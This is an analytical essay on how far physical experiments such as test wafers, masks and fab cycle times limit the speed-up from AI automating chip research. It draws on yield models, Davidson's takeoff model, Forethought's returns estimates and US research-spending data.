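# How far physical experiments limit the gains from automating chip research

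## How a new generation of AI chips is developed

Semiconductor research and development aims to make chips that do more computing per dollar and per watt. Part of the work is cognitive labour done at a computer, such as designing circuits, simulating transistors, deciding what to try next and working out why a batch of chips failed. The other part is physical. Engineers run silicon discs through factory equipment and measure the results, often after waiting months. AI systems may come to do most of the cognitive labour, and better chips would then let more of those systems run. How much faster chips would improve depends on how far cognitive labour can replace physical work, because adding AI researchers does not add factory equipment.

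### The companies and the basic process

Nvidia designs processors that many of the largest AI systems run on, but it owns no chip factory, or fab. ASML's *How microchips are made* lists it with Qualcomm and AMD among the "fabless" companies, which leave production to others. TSMC, in Taiwan, is a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs under contract. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. All the manufacturers buy machines from toolmakers. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the systems that print patterns on silicon, and Lam Research, in the United States, builds machines that etch those patterns into it.

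A wafer is a polished disc of almost pure silicon, usually 300 mm across, sliced from an ingot. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, describes how a fab builds chips on it. One machine deposits a thin film and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive material. A lithography machine then projects light through a mask, which ASML's *Lithography principles* defines as a blueprint of the pattern to print. The light changes the resist chemically, so the fab can wash part of it away and etch the pattern into the film beneath. A beam of ions adjusts how well parts of the silicon conduct. The fab repeats these steps for every layer, up to 100 in a modern chip, and each layer must align with the others to within nanometres. The whole sequence takes hundreds of steps and up to four months according to ASML's general guide, or thousands of steps and more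 than three months according to Li.

For a designer such as Nvidia, most of the work before manufacturing happens in software. Verification alone, which means proving that a design does what it should, can take up to 70% of a project's effort, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* (EDA stands for electronic design automation, the software for laying out and checking chips). The designer then releases the finished design for mask-making and manufacture, a step called tape-out, and tests the physical chips that come back. A set of advanced masks costs tens of millions of dollars, the first version of a chip rarely goes into production, and every further attempt adds months.

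### From materials research to volume production

Before anyone can tape out a design, a manufacturer has to develop the process that will make it. Manufacturers develop these processes in generations called process nodes, which they sell under names such as 10 nm, N2 or 18A. Engineers once expected each full node, such as the move from 130 nm to 90 nm, to shrink linear dimensions to about 0.7 of their previous size, which roughly halves a circuit's area. According to WikiChip, the names stopped matching physical measurements when the transistor changed shape.

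TSMC works on several nodes at once, each at a different stage, so its annual report for 2025 shows roughly how a node develops from early research onward. The earliest work it describes is on laboratory transistors made with carbon nanotubes or sheets of exotic semiconductors, part of a programme on materials and devices that TSMC may adopt in ten years or later. A14, the node that TSMC is developing to improve on its 2 nm technology, is closer to use. For A14, TSMC is setting up a baseline (a first complete sequence of manufacturing steps) and raising the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). TSMC also gave baseline set-up as the focus for A14 in its report for 2024, so this stage alone has spread over two calendar years.

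The 2 nm node, N2, was further along. TSMC set up the factories for it in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in 2024. During 2025, its engineers moved from consolidating the baseline process to improving yield and testing reliability, customers taped out more new designs, and volume production began.

Engineers turn a first baseline into a sellable process mostly by repeating the same steps. Shang-Yi Chiang, who formerly led research and development at TSMC, described these steps in a 2022 interview for the Computer History Museum, which the blog post *six cycle to complete one generation (TSMC)* (2025) quotes. His engineers simulated a process to get an idea, then checked it by running a group of test wafers with "splits", meaning that some wafers got a different treatment from others. When the wafers came out of the fab, the engineers measured and analysed them, changed the process and ran it again.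 Each round is a learning cycle, and Chiang thought a generation takes roughly six.

Simulation already replaces some of these wafers. In an article published by the trade association SEMI, David Fried of Lam Research writes that "virtual fabrication" can run the equivalent of thousands of wafers in days instead of months, and can vary machine settings far more widely than a real fab could. His company sells the software, which is a reason to discount the claim somewhat. Simulations can also depend on physical measurements. Li writes that ASML corrects mask patterns by computer, using algorithms together with data from the machines and from test wafers. A simulation that needs this kind of calibration reduces the number of experiments but still requires some.

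Engineers also save time by making the experiment smaller. In *Process Development and Process Integration of Semiconductor Devices*, a lecture that draws on fifteen years at IBM and Texas Instruments, Tinker says that finished products take a long time to reach final test, and that finding the physical cause of a failure takes a long time after that. A short loop avoids much of this delay by running a wafer through only a few manufacturing steps. Engineers at SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, used one to study vertical connections through the silicon, which let them test their wafers electrically after the first layer of metal. They chose a short loop because full product runs tend to be too slow and expensive for judging a new step, according to the abstract of *Short Loop Electrical and Reliability Learning for Through Silicon Via*.

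Short loops were first used mainly for a chip's wiring layers. *Yield Learning and Process Optimization on 65-nm CMOS Technology* (DeBord and Sridhar, 2007) describes how Texas Instruments extended them to the isolation, gate and contact steps around the transistor, and used them to find and remove causes of defects. *Innovations in design of backend interconnect short loop test chips* (Thakurta, 2024) adds that short loops let teams improve the wiring and the transistors separately, without waiting for each other. Full runs remain necessary because a short loop cannot reveal a fault that arises only when the steps it includes interact with the steps it leaves out.

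Once the process is good enough, the manufacturer freezes it and starts risk production. Kevin O'Buckley of Intel, in Tom's Hardware's *Intel announces 18A process node has entered risk production* (2025), said the risk comes from scaling from hundreds of units a day to hundreds of thousands. Before this stage, test wafers typically carry prototypes of many designs. In risk production, the fab fills whole wafers with a single design, and customers who want an early start accept weaker promises about yield. TSMC completed this stage for 2 nm with 5,000 wafers, according to TechNode's *TSMC completes risk production of 2nm process with 5000 wafers* (2025).

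### Yield and defect density

Yield decides whether a process is worth selling, and a simple formula connects it to the cleanliness of the process. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, derives it in a few lines. Suppose that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a chip. If the chip has area A, and there are on average D defects per square centimetre, the average chip carries A × D defects. The probability that a given chip has none is then

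yield = exp(−A × D).

For a chip of 8 cm², about the size of a large AI processor, the formula gives a yield of about 45% at 0.1 defects per cm² and about 2% at 0.5. A 300 mm wafer has room for at most 88 such chips, so about 40 would work at the lower defect density and one or two at the higher. Chip size affects yield just as much. At 0.5 defects per cm², a 1 cm² chip would still yield about 61%. This is why Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, objected to yield percentages given without a chip size, in a post that TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%* reproduces. Defect density allows a fair comparison between processes even when the chip size isn't given.

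The 2% figure is too low. Real defects cluster, so many of them land on chips that other defects have already ruined, and the formula therefore understates the yield of large chips and of chips that average more than one defect. A common correction is yield = (1 + A × D/c)^−c, where a small c means strong clustering. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008) puts c at 1.5 to 2 for typical memory chips and microprocessors. With c = 2, the two yields become 51% and 11%, so the second process still has a serious yield problem.

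Leachman also separates two sources of loss, and the distinction affects what additional analysis could achieve. Baseline defects are random, and reducing them takes cleaner processes and equipment. Systematic losses form patterns, such as a ring of dead chips at the wafer's edge or a run of bad batches, which engineers can often trace to a cause. Progress on these is typically faster. In a survey of fabs at five companies in 2002 and 2003, Leachman and a colleague found the two kinds of loss to be of comparable size. The processes in that survey are now very old, but the finding suggests that good analysis of existing measurements could have helped reduce a large share of the losses.

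A large part of those measurements comes from production itself. At its 2025 technology symposium, TSMC showed defect density for its recent nodes from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it. Defect density kept falling as output grew. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that TSMC named production volume and product variety as the main drivers of faster improvement, because they expose problems sooner. A large number of AI engineers could study this data as soon as it arrived, but they would still have to wait for the wafers to be made.

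### The feedback loop and the returns parameter

If AI systems did all the cognitive work at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and other chip companies, they would design better chips. The same money would then pay for more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would design still better chips. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, calls this the chip technology feedback loop. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats the loop separately from improving AI software and building more chip factories.

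Such a loop speeds up or peters out depending on the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times chip performance per dollar doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles. Doubling that input doubles performance per dollar if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that spending on chips stays constant. Each doubling of cumulative research requires twice as much new work as the one before. If r is 1, each doubling of research also doubles chip performance, so the chips can run twice as many AI researchers and the next doubling takes as long as the last. If r is 2, the chips can run four times as many researchers, and the next doubling takes half as long. If r is 0.5, they can run only about 1.4 times as many, and the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1, because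 the number of researchers grows faster than the amount of work.

The acceleration would not last forever. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) describes it as the steep part of an S-curve, because r drops below 1 and growth slows as a technology nears its physical limits.

All of this assumes that AI supplies every input. For Forethought, this is partly a matter of definition, since it counts only the cognitive work as chip technology and therefore calls chip technology "virtual". But it also notes that hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world, and better chips do not multiply test wafers, masks or prototype tools the way they multiply AI researchers.

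### How experiments could limit the gains

The mildest possibility is that experiments only lower the returns to research. If part of every advance comes from physical work, doubling only the thinking less than doubles the research input. Progress still accelerates as long as the reduced returns exceed 1. Forethought, for instance, lowers a rough estimate of the returns, r, from 5 to 3 by assuming that thinking makes up 60% of hardware research. In the history of a chip technology, this limit would appear as smaller and smaller gains from adding engineers or computing, but the gains would never stop.

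A ceiling on research speed is more serious. There may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from one test wafer, however clever the analysis. If so, with a fixed supply of wafers, adding AI researchers would speed up research only up to some maximum, even if r were very high. A company can raise this ceiling by buying more wafers and tools, but its progress would then depend on how fast it could expand that supply. A project under this limit would have more ideas than its machines could test.

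Extra wafers help much less when the limit is a minimum waiting time. A fab that starts a hundred batches on the same day gets its first result no sooner than a fab that starts one. The delay matters because, in much of development, engineers need one result before they can choose the next step. Chip History Center's *Faster learning cycles* gives an example from the measurement stage. When companies centralised or outsourced their laboratory analysis to save money, the time to get an answer rose from a day or less to one or two weeks. In the worst case, this adds 13 days per cycle, which puts the slower company a full quarter behind after seven cycles.

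The same calculation applies to wafers. If a full run takes three months, Chiang's six learning cycles take a year and a half, however many researchers there are. With better thinking, researchers can choose more informative experiments and perhaps learn as much in four cycles as in six. A larger batch with more splits can also reduce the number of cycles by testing several guesses at once. Neither makes a wafer move through the fab faster. After the research is done, manufacturers still have to fit the new technology into their factories and produce a stock of chips before any additional AI researcher can run on them, which Forethought expects to take many months.

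## The takeoff model that gives experiments a fixed share of chip research

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, models the chip technology feedback loop with equations that include physical experiments. Davidson wanted to know how long AI would take to go from doing 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to doing all of them.

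### The equation for research input

Davidson treats hardware research as a large number of tasks. Physical capital does a fixed fraction of them, α, because some questions about materials and new chip designs need experiments. The other tasks are cognitive. People do them now, and AI may do them later. Once AI does all of them, the research input in a year is

I = K^α × C^(1−α).

K is the researchers' physical capital, which in a fab would include test wafers, masks and prototype tools. C is AI labour, meaning the computing power that AI systems use for research, adjusted for the quality of their software. Before automation, human labour takes the place of C. The equation is a Cobb–Douglas function. Doubling both inputs doubles the research, but doubling only C multiplies it by 2^(1−α), or about 1.6 if α is 0.3.

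Davidson's best guess for α is 0.3, which he bases on spending data. In a Cobb–Douglas function, a company that allocates its budget optimally spends a fraction α of it on physical capital, whatever the prices. According to a footnote, labour accounts for 65% of research costs in the data, and perhaps as much as 90%, depending on whether certain categories of spending count as labour or capital, which implies an α between 0.1 and 0.35. However, Davidson points out that the data cover research and development in general. They presumably include a lot of work, such as writing software, that needs far less equipment than developing a manufacturing process.

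He also assumes that all labour in hardware research is cognitive, and suggests counting any manual work as physical capital. The wages of technicians who load and repair machines would then belong in α, though a company's accounts list them as labour. Both points are reasons to think α is higher for chips than for research in general, but neither is enough to estimate the difference.

Even an accurate spending share is mainly useful for estimating the effect of small changes. If cognitive labour makes up 70% of the input today, 10% more of it gives about 7% more research. To calculate what 100 times as much would give, Davidson has to assume that the share stays at 70% however much cognitive labour grows relative to experiments. Most of the disagreement about experiments is about this assumption.

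### When chip progress accelerates

To derive the condition for acceleration from the equation, suppose that spending on chips, the supply of experiments and the quality of AI software stay constant, and that new chips replace old ones immediately.

1. Cumulative research doubles. By the definition of r, chip performance per dollar rises by a factor of 2^r.
2. The same spending now pays for 2^r times as much computing, so AI labour C also rises by a factor of 2^r.
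3. K has not changed, so the research input per year rises by a factor of (2^r)^(1−α), which equals 2^(r(1−α)).
4. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much new research as the last one. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, the time it takes changes by a factor of 2 / 2^(r(1−α)).

The next doubling is faster than the last if this factor is below 1, and that requires

r(1−α) > 1.

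Davidson calls the result a "hardware singularity" if the condition holds and a "hardware fizzle" if it does not. The effective returns, r(1−α), are the returns that remain when only cognitive labour grows.

Historical data on research spending and computing per dollar suggest that r has been about 5. Davidson's forecast that 17% annual growth in research inputs would eventually lead to 88% annual growth in computing per dollar implies 5.2. With α = 0.3, the effective returns are 5.2 × 0.7, or about 3.6. Each doubling of cumulative research would then take about a sixth as long as the one before, compared with about an eighteenth if thinking were the only input. Experiments therefore slow the acceleration a great deal, but to stop it they would have to make up about 81% of the research input (1 − 1/5.2), rather than 30%.

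| Experiment share (α) | Effective returns if r is 5.2 | Research input from 100 times the cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.7 | 63 times |
| 0.30 | 3.6 | 25 times |
| 0.40 | 3.1 | 16 times |
| 0.60 | 2.1 | 6 times |
| 0.81 | 1.0 | 2.4 times |

The discount for experiments is necessary because r is estimated from historical data, and rising research budgets in that period paid for more equipment as well as more researchers. Davidson's simplest assumption is that the two grew at the same rate, so an r of 5.2 is the return to expanding both together. The data provide much less evidence about the return to expanding only the thinking.

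Davidson argues that duplicated work, by contrast, needs no further discount, because researchers in the past also duplicated each other's work and the historical figure already reflects it. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes", and it happens when many researchers work at once and some repeat what others are doing.

The condition for acceleration also doesn't determine how fast progress would be at the start. In Davidson's example, doubling chip performance takes 1 million researcher-years, so 2 million AI researchers would achieve the first doubling in six months. He adds that limited physical capital could make it slower, and his equation gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that the AI researchers replaced 20,000 human ones, who would have needed 50 years, and had only those people's tools and wafers. The workforce would be 100 times as large, but research would go only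 25 times as fast, so the first doubling would take two years. That is a long delay by the standards of a fast takeoff, even though the effective returns are still 3.6.

Experiments have a smaller effect on when AI starts to contribute more than humans to the growth of research. While AI does only a fraction f of the cognitive tasks, the exponent on AI labour is (1−α) × f, where 1−α is 0.7. Davidson expects human-driven inputs to hardware research to grow by 17% a year once companies recognise what AI could do. If AI labour grows by 100% a year, it contributes 0.7 × f × 100% to the growth of research, which overtakes the human contribution when AI does roughly a quarter of the tasks. If research needed no experiments, AI would overtake humans at 17% of the tasks.

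### Why the equation has no ceiling

Experiments are essential in a Cobb–Douglas function, because the research input is zero if K is zero, no matter how much thinking there is. But as long as K is above zero, more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. With α = 0.3 and a fixed supply of experiments, 10,000 times the cognitive labour gives about 630 times the research input, and a million times the labour gives about 16,000 times. Reaching 100 times the research input takes about 720 times the labour. Each equal increase in research input requires more additional labour than the last, but there is no limit to how fast research can go with enough labour.

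This is a strong assumption, as cutting the experiments shows. According to the equation, a company that lost 99% of its tools and wafers could keep research going at the same speed with about seven times the cognitive labour. If it kept only a millionth of them, it would need about 370 times the labour. TSMC ran 5,000 wafers in risk production for its 2 nm process, and a millionth of that is less than half of one large AI processor, which is too little to develop a manufacturing process from, no matter how much analysis is done.

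Economists often use Cobb–Douglas functions as approximations close to the mix of inputs they have observed, so the equation may still be reasonable for a company with twice as many engineers per wafer. But automation could multiply the thinking by 100 or more while the number of wafers stays the same, and no chip company has ever worked with such a mix. The spending data behind α = 0.3 would look the same whether or not there was a ceiling on research output just beyond today's mix of inputs.

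The equation also leaves out waiting time. If research went 25 times as fast, Chiang's six learning cycles would take about 22 days instead of 18 months. Those 22 days are less than a quarter of the time a single wafer spends in the fab.

Davidson does include some delays. His full model tracks the number of new chips that factories make each year, and it has an optional lag between designing a chip and starting to manufacture it. He also considers the condition for acceleration less important for hardware than for software, because companies would need time to print enough of the new chips. But these delays come after the research has succeeded, so they do not limit how quickly researchers can learn from a fab.

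### Forethought's revised estimate

Davidson returned to the question in 2025 with Hadshar and MacAskill, in the Forethought note that lowers r from 5 to 3 by assuming that thinking makes up 60% of hardware research. In the 2023 equations, this is an α of 0.4. The note then adjusts the result several times.

First, they roughly double their estimate of r, to about 6, because better chips let a company train more capable AI researchers as well as run more of them. This changes step 2 of the derivation above, because doubling chip performance now helps research more than doubling the number of researchers would. Next, they lower the estimate to perhaps 4, because r falls as researchers use up the easier improvements. Finally, they reduce it again, without giving a number, in deference to experts who think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They still expect r to be comfortably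 above 1.

The doubling affects the result more than the exact experiment share does. Without the doubling, the same proportional reduction for easier improvements would lower r from 3 to 2, which is still enough for acceleration. Before the final, unquantified reduction, experiments would have to make up about 70% of the input to lower the estimate to 1, or about 85% if the doubling is right. An error of 10 or 20 percentage points in the assumed share would therefore not change the conclusion, but an error in the form of the equation could, because a ceiling on research speed would also limit more capable researchers.

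The reductions for physical limits may deserve more attention than they get. In its companion essay, Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold if it approached Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. If r stayed at 5.2, a hundredfold improvement would take only 1.3 doublings of cumulative research, and a millionfold improvement would take 3.8. So either r falls sharply long before chips reach these limits, or the acceleration ends after a few doublings of cumulative research.

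Forethought puts the probability of acceleration at 65%, which may seem low given an estimate of about 4. It describes the probability as very rough, and the figure already leaves aside human obstacles such as regulation. In discussing how the feedback loops are related, Forethought mentions one source of doubt: more intelligence might not help much if researchers in many fields are already close to bottlenecks unrelated to thinking. A shortage of wafers would be such a bottleneck. Forethought's range for software, 0.5 to 2, explicitly accounts for limited computing power for experiments. The calculation for chips allows for experiments only through the 60% share, so a ceiling could enter the 65% only as general uncertainty.

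### Whether chip technology is "virtual"

Forethought counts only the thinking as chip technology, so it can call chip technology "virtual" and still accept that experiments are physical. But it also writes that better AI "straightforwardly" leads to better chip technology, whereas in chip production AI would have to work through robots. Better AI does not straightforwardly produce better chips, because the ideas it generates still have to be tested in a fab.

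In the companion essay, the need for experiments helps explain why AI would automate chip research later than software research. AI companies train their systems on tasks with automatic feedback, which is harder to generate when checking an answer takes a physical test. This is a sensible reason to expect later automation, but AI researchers would still need experiments to test their ideas afterwards. The calculation of the returns allows for this through the 60% share, so the estimate of 3 is more careful than the word "virtual" suggests.

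A single share also has to cover work as different as chip design at Nvidia, which happens mostly in software, and process development at TSMC, which depends on wafers. If AI became extremely good at design but process development hardly sped up, an average of the two could be a poor estimate of how fast chips improved.

### The complete takeoff model and GATE

Davidson uses the Cobb–Douglas version to explain his ideas, and says that it leaves out certain bottlenecks. His simulations use a more general form. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research, and all three are constant elasticity of substitution (CES) functions. In a CES function, the parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace another. The equation with a fixed experiment share is the special case in which ρ is 0. When ρ is below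 0, holding one input fixed limits how far output can rise, however much the other inputs grow.

In the complete model, the gains from automating cognitive work have a ceiling. As AI does more of the thinking, the automated tasks become less important, and the remaining ones, including experiments, limit progress more than they would in the Cobb–Douglas version. For the economy as a whole, Davidson puts the GDP gain from unlimited cognitive labour at only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay fixed.

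He chose a looser limit for research than for GDP because he thought billions of copies of the smartest people, running at 100 times normal speed, would probably accelerate research a lot, but could not increase the supply of goods and services by nearly as much with existing technology. This intuition is about research in general, and it is more plausible for mathematics or software than for a process in which each full run takes months. The choice of ρ matters a great deal because, once research speed has a ceiling, the simple equation's value of 3.6 no longer guarantees continued acceleration, even though it is well above the threshold of 1.

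Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, took another approach in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy. It does not separate experiments from labour at all. The growth rate of hardware efficiency, H, which is the computing that a dollar of hardware provides per year, depends on total spending on hardware research, I:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ.

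Here θ sets the basic productivity of research. A positive φ means further improvements become harder as chips get better, and λ determines how much progress speeds up when spending rises. If spending grows steadily, H eventually grows λ/φ times as fast as spending, so λ/φ plays the role of r.

Epoch chose total spending to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. Users who believe that reliance on human researchers will slow progress can lower λ. The same adjustment could represent experiments. If K is fixed and extra money pays only for thinking, I^λ in Davidson's equation becomes a constant times C^(λ(1−α)), so an experiment share of 30% has the same effect as cutting λ by 30%. Both approaches make each increase in spending less effective, but they share the limitation that enough spending can still push research to any speed.

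*GATE* does have a ceiling on hardware efficiency, H. Growth in H slows as it approaches a maximum that the user sets, and halves when H is halfway there on a logarithmic scale. This ceiling limits how good chips can become, even for a company with unlimited wafers, but it doesn't model how much a shortage of wafers would slow progress. Higher research spending in GATE implicitly pays for experiments as well as thinking, so a user studying a company whose AI workforce grows a hundredfold while its fab stays the same size has to add the fab's limit on experiments by hand.

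## What chip companies spend on engineers, test wafers and tools

Davidson based his experiment share, α, of 0.3 on research spending in general, but chip research could well need more equipment than average. Companies' published accounts are little help in checking this because they usually give research and development as a single total, but US government statistics break down chip companies' research costs by type.

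### Official figures on research costs

Companies that make semiconductors and other electronic components spent $49.3 billion on research in the United States in 2022, and companies that make chip-making machinery spent $5.4 billion. These figures come from *Business Enterprise Research and Development* (2024), which is based on a compulsory annual survey by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation. The table shows what the money paid for, as a percentage of each industry's research cost, with software publishers for comparison.

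| Type of cost, 2022 | Semiconductors | Chip-making machinery | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, including stock and temporary staff | 63.6 | 57.0 | 80.3 |
| Materials and supplies | 9.5 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| Depreciation | 5.6 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| Leases and minor equipment | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Royalties and purchased services | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Other | 18.5 | 20.7 | 10.0 |

Materials, depreciation, leases and minor equipment are the research costs most likely to come from experiments. Together they make up 16% of research costs in semiconductors and 21% in chip-making machinery, compared with about 5% in software. By this measure, semiconductor research is no more physical than research in US manufacturing as a whole, where the share is also 16%.

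The main uncertainty is the "other" category. α for semiconductors would be about 0.16 if that category all paid for overheads such as administration, and 0.36 if everything except labour counted as experiments. Some of the category is probably overhead, because the survey's definition of research includes administrative costs. But it might also include masks and prototype wafers that design companies buy from foundries.

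The labour share seems fairly stable. Moris and Rhodes (2024), in *U.S. Business R&D in Semiconductor-Related Industries*, report 66% for semiconductors and 58% for machinery in 2021, from the same survey. SIA (2024), the US semiconductor industry's trade association, puts wages and salaries at 75% of research spending on average. But it was arguing for a tax deduction that it says helps companies expand their research workforce. A high wage share supports that argument, so the official 66% is the better figure to use.

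Even the official figures have gaps. They cover only research in the United States, so they leave out TSMC's work in Taiwan and ASML's in the Netherlands. The semiconductor category also includes makers of circuit boards and connectors, and it doesn't separate companies that only design chips from those that manufacture them. Some companies had also been reporting costs that were not really research. Their corrections in the 2023 survey made that year's total noticeably lower than it would otherwise have been, but NCSES will not revise the figures for 2022. Nobody outside the survey can tell which types of cost those companies had overstated.

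### Equipment that the research budget leaves out

The survey counts the price of a research machine as a research cost gradually, through depreciation over the machine's life, rather than all at once in the year a company buys it. In an expanding industry, depreciation therefore understates what companies currently spend on equipment.

Moris and Rhodes report that semiconductor companies invested $5.0 billion in buildings, equipment and software for research in 2021, nearly twice the $2.8 billion of depreciation that the industry reported for 2022. These purchases reflect spending better than depreciation does, and NCSES also uses purchases in place of depreciation when it compares US research with other countries'. For semiconductors, this substitution raises physical costs from $8.1 billion to $10.3 billion and total costs from $49.3 billion to $51.6 billion, so the physical share becomes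 20%. For machinery, purchases of $314 million were lower than depreciation of $400 million, so the share falls from 21% to 20%. Because the calculation combines purchases from 2021 with other costs from 2022, differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

Some of this capital has nothing to do with experiments. Machinery and equipment made up 64% of the semiconductor industry's research investment, and the rest included buildings and software. Even the equipment may include computers for simulating transistors or checking designs. Accountants count both servers and etching machines as equipment, but a company can add servers without needing more wafers, so estimates of α should group computers with thinking rather than with experiments.

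Other accounting practices leave some of the cost of experiments out of research spending. A manufacturer may run test wafers on machines it bought for production, and may not record any of the machines' price as research. Semiconductor companies invested $32.0 billion in capital in the United States in 2021, of which $27 billion was not for research. If development work used 10% of that equipment, the physical share would rise from 20% to 24%.

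Manufacturers also learn from wafers that they sell. TSMC named production volume as one of the main drivers of falling defect density, so some of its most useful data comes from wafers that customers pay for. The survey counts routine product testing and quality control only when they are an integral part of a research project, so research budgets can leave out almost all the cost of this learning.

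### Technicians and toolmakers

Davidson's definition of α also includes technicians' wages, because their work is physical. According to Moris and Rhodes, technicians and equivalent staff made up about 10,000 of the 93,000 people in US semiconductor research in 2021. At the machinery companies, they made up about 6,000 of 14,000.

The survey does not give technicians' pay separately. If they earn half as much as researchers, their wages amount to about 3.5% of research costs in semiconductors and 16% in machinery. Counting those wages as spending on experiments rather than thinking raises α from 0.20 to 0.235 for semiconductors and to 0.36 for machinery. So toolmakers' research is considerably more physical than their equipment budgets suggest. The estimate assumes that technicians do only physical work and that researchers do none. Some researchers certainly work in the laboratory, and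 counting their time there would raise α further.

A related problem is that equipment costs include other companies' thinking. When TSMC buys a lithography machine, part of the price pays for ASML's research, which is mostly spent on engineers. US machinery companies spent about 18% of their domestic sales on research in 2021. If 64% of that went to thinking, as the estimate above implies, about $12 of every $100 that a manufacturer spends on tools pays for thinking.

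Correcting for this lowers the semiconductor industry's α by less than one percentage point, but it matters more over a longer period. Automated researchers at a toolmaker could design better or cheaper machines, which would give a manufacturer more experiments for the same money, but only after the toolmaker had built, tested and delivered the machines.

### The price of masks and wafers

For a design company, the clearest experimental cost is making a trial version of the chip. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a mask set cost tens of millions of dollars, and most chips need more than one. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that a design at the most advanced node costs more than $500 million, about double the cost at the previous node. No official statistics cover either cost.

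If a $500 million project includes two mask sets at $30 million each, the masks account for $60 million, or 12% of the cost. One set at $20 million would be 4%, and three at $40 million each would be 24%.

Prototype wafers add little to the project's cost. Foundries do not publish their prices, but at an assumed $30,000 per processed wafer at a leading node, a hundred prototype wafers would cost $3 million, less than 1% of the total. The foundry spends much more on wafers to develop the process. At the same price, the 5,000 wafers that TSMC ran in risk production for its 2 nm process would be worth $150 million, and risk production was only the last stage before volume production. TSMC's own cost per wafer could be lower than the customer's price, which includes a profit, or higher if expensive development machines stand idle between batches.

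A small part of the official data offers a rough check on the 12%. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company* covers research that companies did for outside payers in 2023. Semiconductor companies did $3.4 billion of it. Labour made up 81% of that, and materials, depreciation, leases and minor equipment only 7%. In 2021, foreign companies paid for about nine-tenths of such work. The survey counts a foreign owner as an outside payer, so the figure may include a lot of chip design that US subsidiaries do for foreign parents. If so, an α of around 0.1 for design is plausible, but the table doesn't show how much of the work was design.

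### Estimates of α by kind of company

The calculation for a design company uses only the masks, which gives an α of 0.12 and a range from 0.04 to 0.24.

For a manufacturer, the semiconductor industry's average is too low if, as seems likely, that average includes many design companies. Suppose that designers do half of the industry's research and have an α of 0.12. The industry's α is 0.235 once technicians' wages count as physical, so the manufacturers' α must be

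2 × 0.235 − 0.12 = 0.35.

Leaving the technicians out lowers this to 0.28. Counting half of the "other" costs as experiments raises the industry's α to 0.324 and the manufacturers' to 0.53. The central estimate is 0.29 if designers do a third of the research and 0.47 if they do two thirds.

The survey already lists machinery companies on their own, so no such separation is necessary for toolmakers. Machinery companies' α is 0.20 counting only equipment and materials, 0.36 with technicians and 0.46 with half of the "other" costs.

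| Kind of company | Low | Central | High | Research input from 100 times the cognitive labour (central α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 58 times |
| Manufacturer | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 20 times |
| Toolmaker | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 19 times |

The toolmaker's low estimate is the most reliable number in the table because it comes almost directly from official data. Its central estimate depends on a guess about technicians' pay. The manufacturer's figures also depend on a guess about how much of the industry's research is design, and they describe US companies, not TSMC. The designer's figures are the least reliable because the mask price and project cost are rough estimates and the number of mask sets is an assumption.

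Davidson's 0.3 and Forethought's 0.4 both fall within the manufacturer's range, so neither looks unreasonable for process development. Both are probably too high for chip design. All of the estimates are well below the 0.81 that would stop the acceleration in Davidson's equation if r is 5.2. With that equation and the central estimates, a hundredfold increase in thinking would speed up design research almost three times as much as process or tool research. Designers would then improve chips much faster than manufacturers could improve the processes for making them, and would depend increasingly on gains within an existing node.

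### Money and waiting time

Experiments can cause long delays even when α is low, because their share of a project's cost doesn't determine how long they take. With three-month wafer runs, Chiang's six learning cycles would take 18 months whether wafers made up 10% of the cost or 50%. Cheaper wafers would shorten the schedule only if the company ran larger batches and so needed fewer cycles.

Each chip researcher has few physical resources today. The semiconductor industry's $8.1 billion of recorded physical costs in 2022, divided among the 93,000 people who worked in its research in 2021, comes to about $87,000 per person per year, enough to buy about three processed wafers at $30,000 each. If the workforce grew a hundredfold and the physical budget stayed the same, each researcher's share would fall to $870 a year. That would buy about 3% of a wafer, or enough silicon for two or three large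 AI processors.

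## The dispute over whether thinking can replace experiments

Davidson's fixed-share equation, with an experiment share of 0.3, implies that chip research would go 25 times as fast if automation multiplied a company's cognitive labour by 100 while its test wafers and tools stayed the same. Economists disagree about whether such an equation still works so far from today's mix of inputs. They have argued mostly about AI software research, where the scarce input is computing power for experiments, but nearly all of their arguments have a counterpart in chip research.

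### The substitution parameter and Amdahl's law

The CES function, which Davidson uses in his full simulations, makes the disagreement precise. With physical experiments K and cognitive labour C, the research input is

I = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ).

K and C are multiples of today's amounts, so both start at 1, and so does I. The two inputs are perfect substitutes if the substitution parameter, ρ, is 1. As ρ approaches 0, the function becomes the Cobb–Douglas equation with its fixed shares, and at very negative values research needs the two inputs in nearly fixed proportions. Instead of ρ, economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. An elasticity of 1 corresponds to ρ = 0, and an elasticity of 0.5 to ρ = −1.

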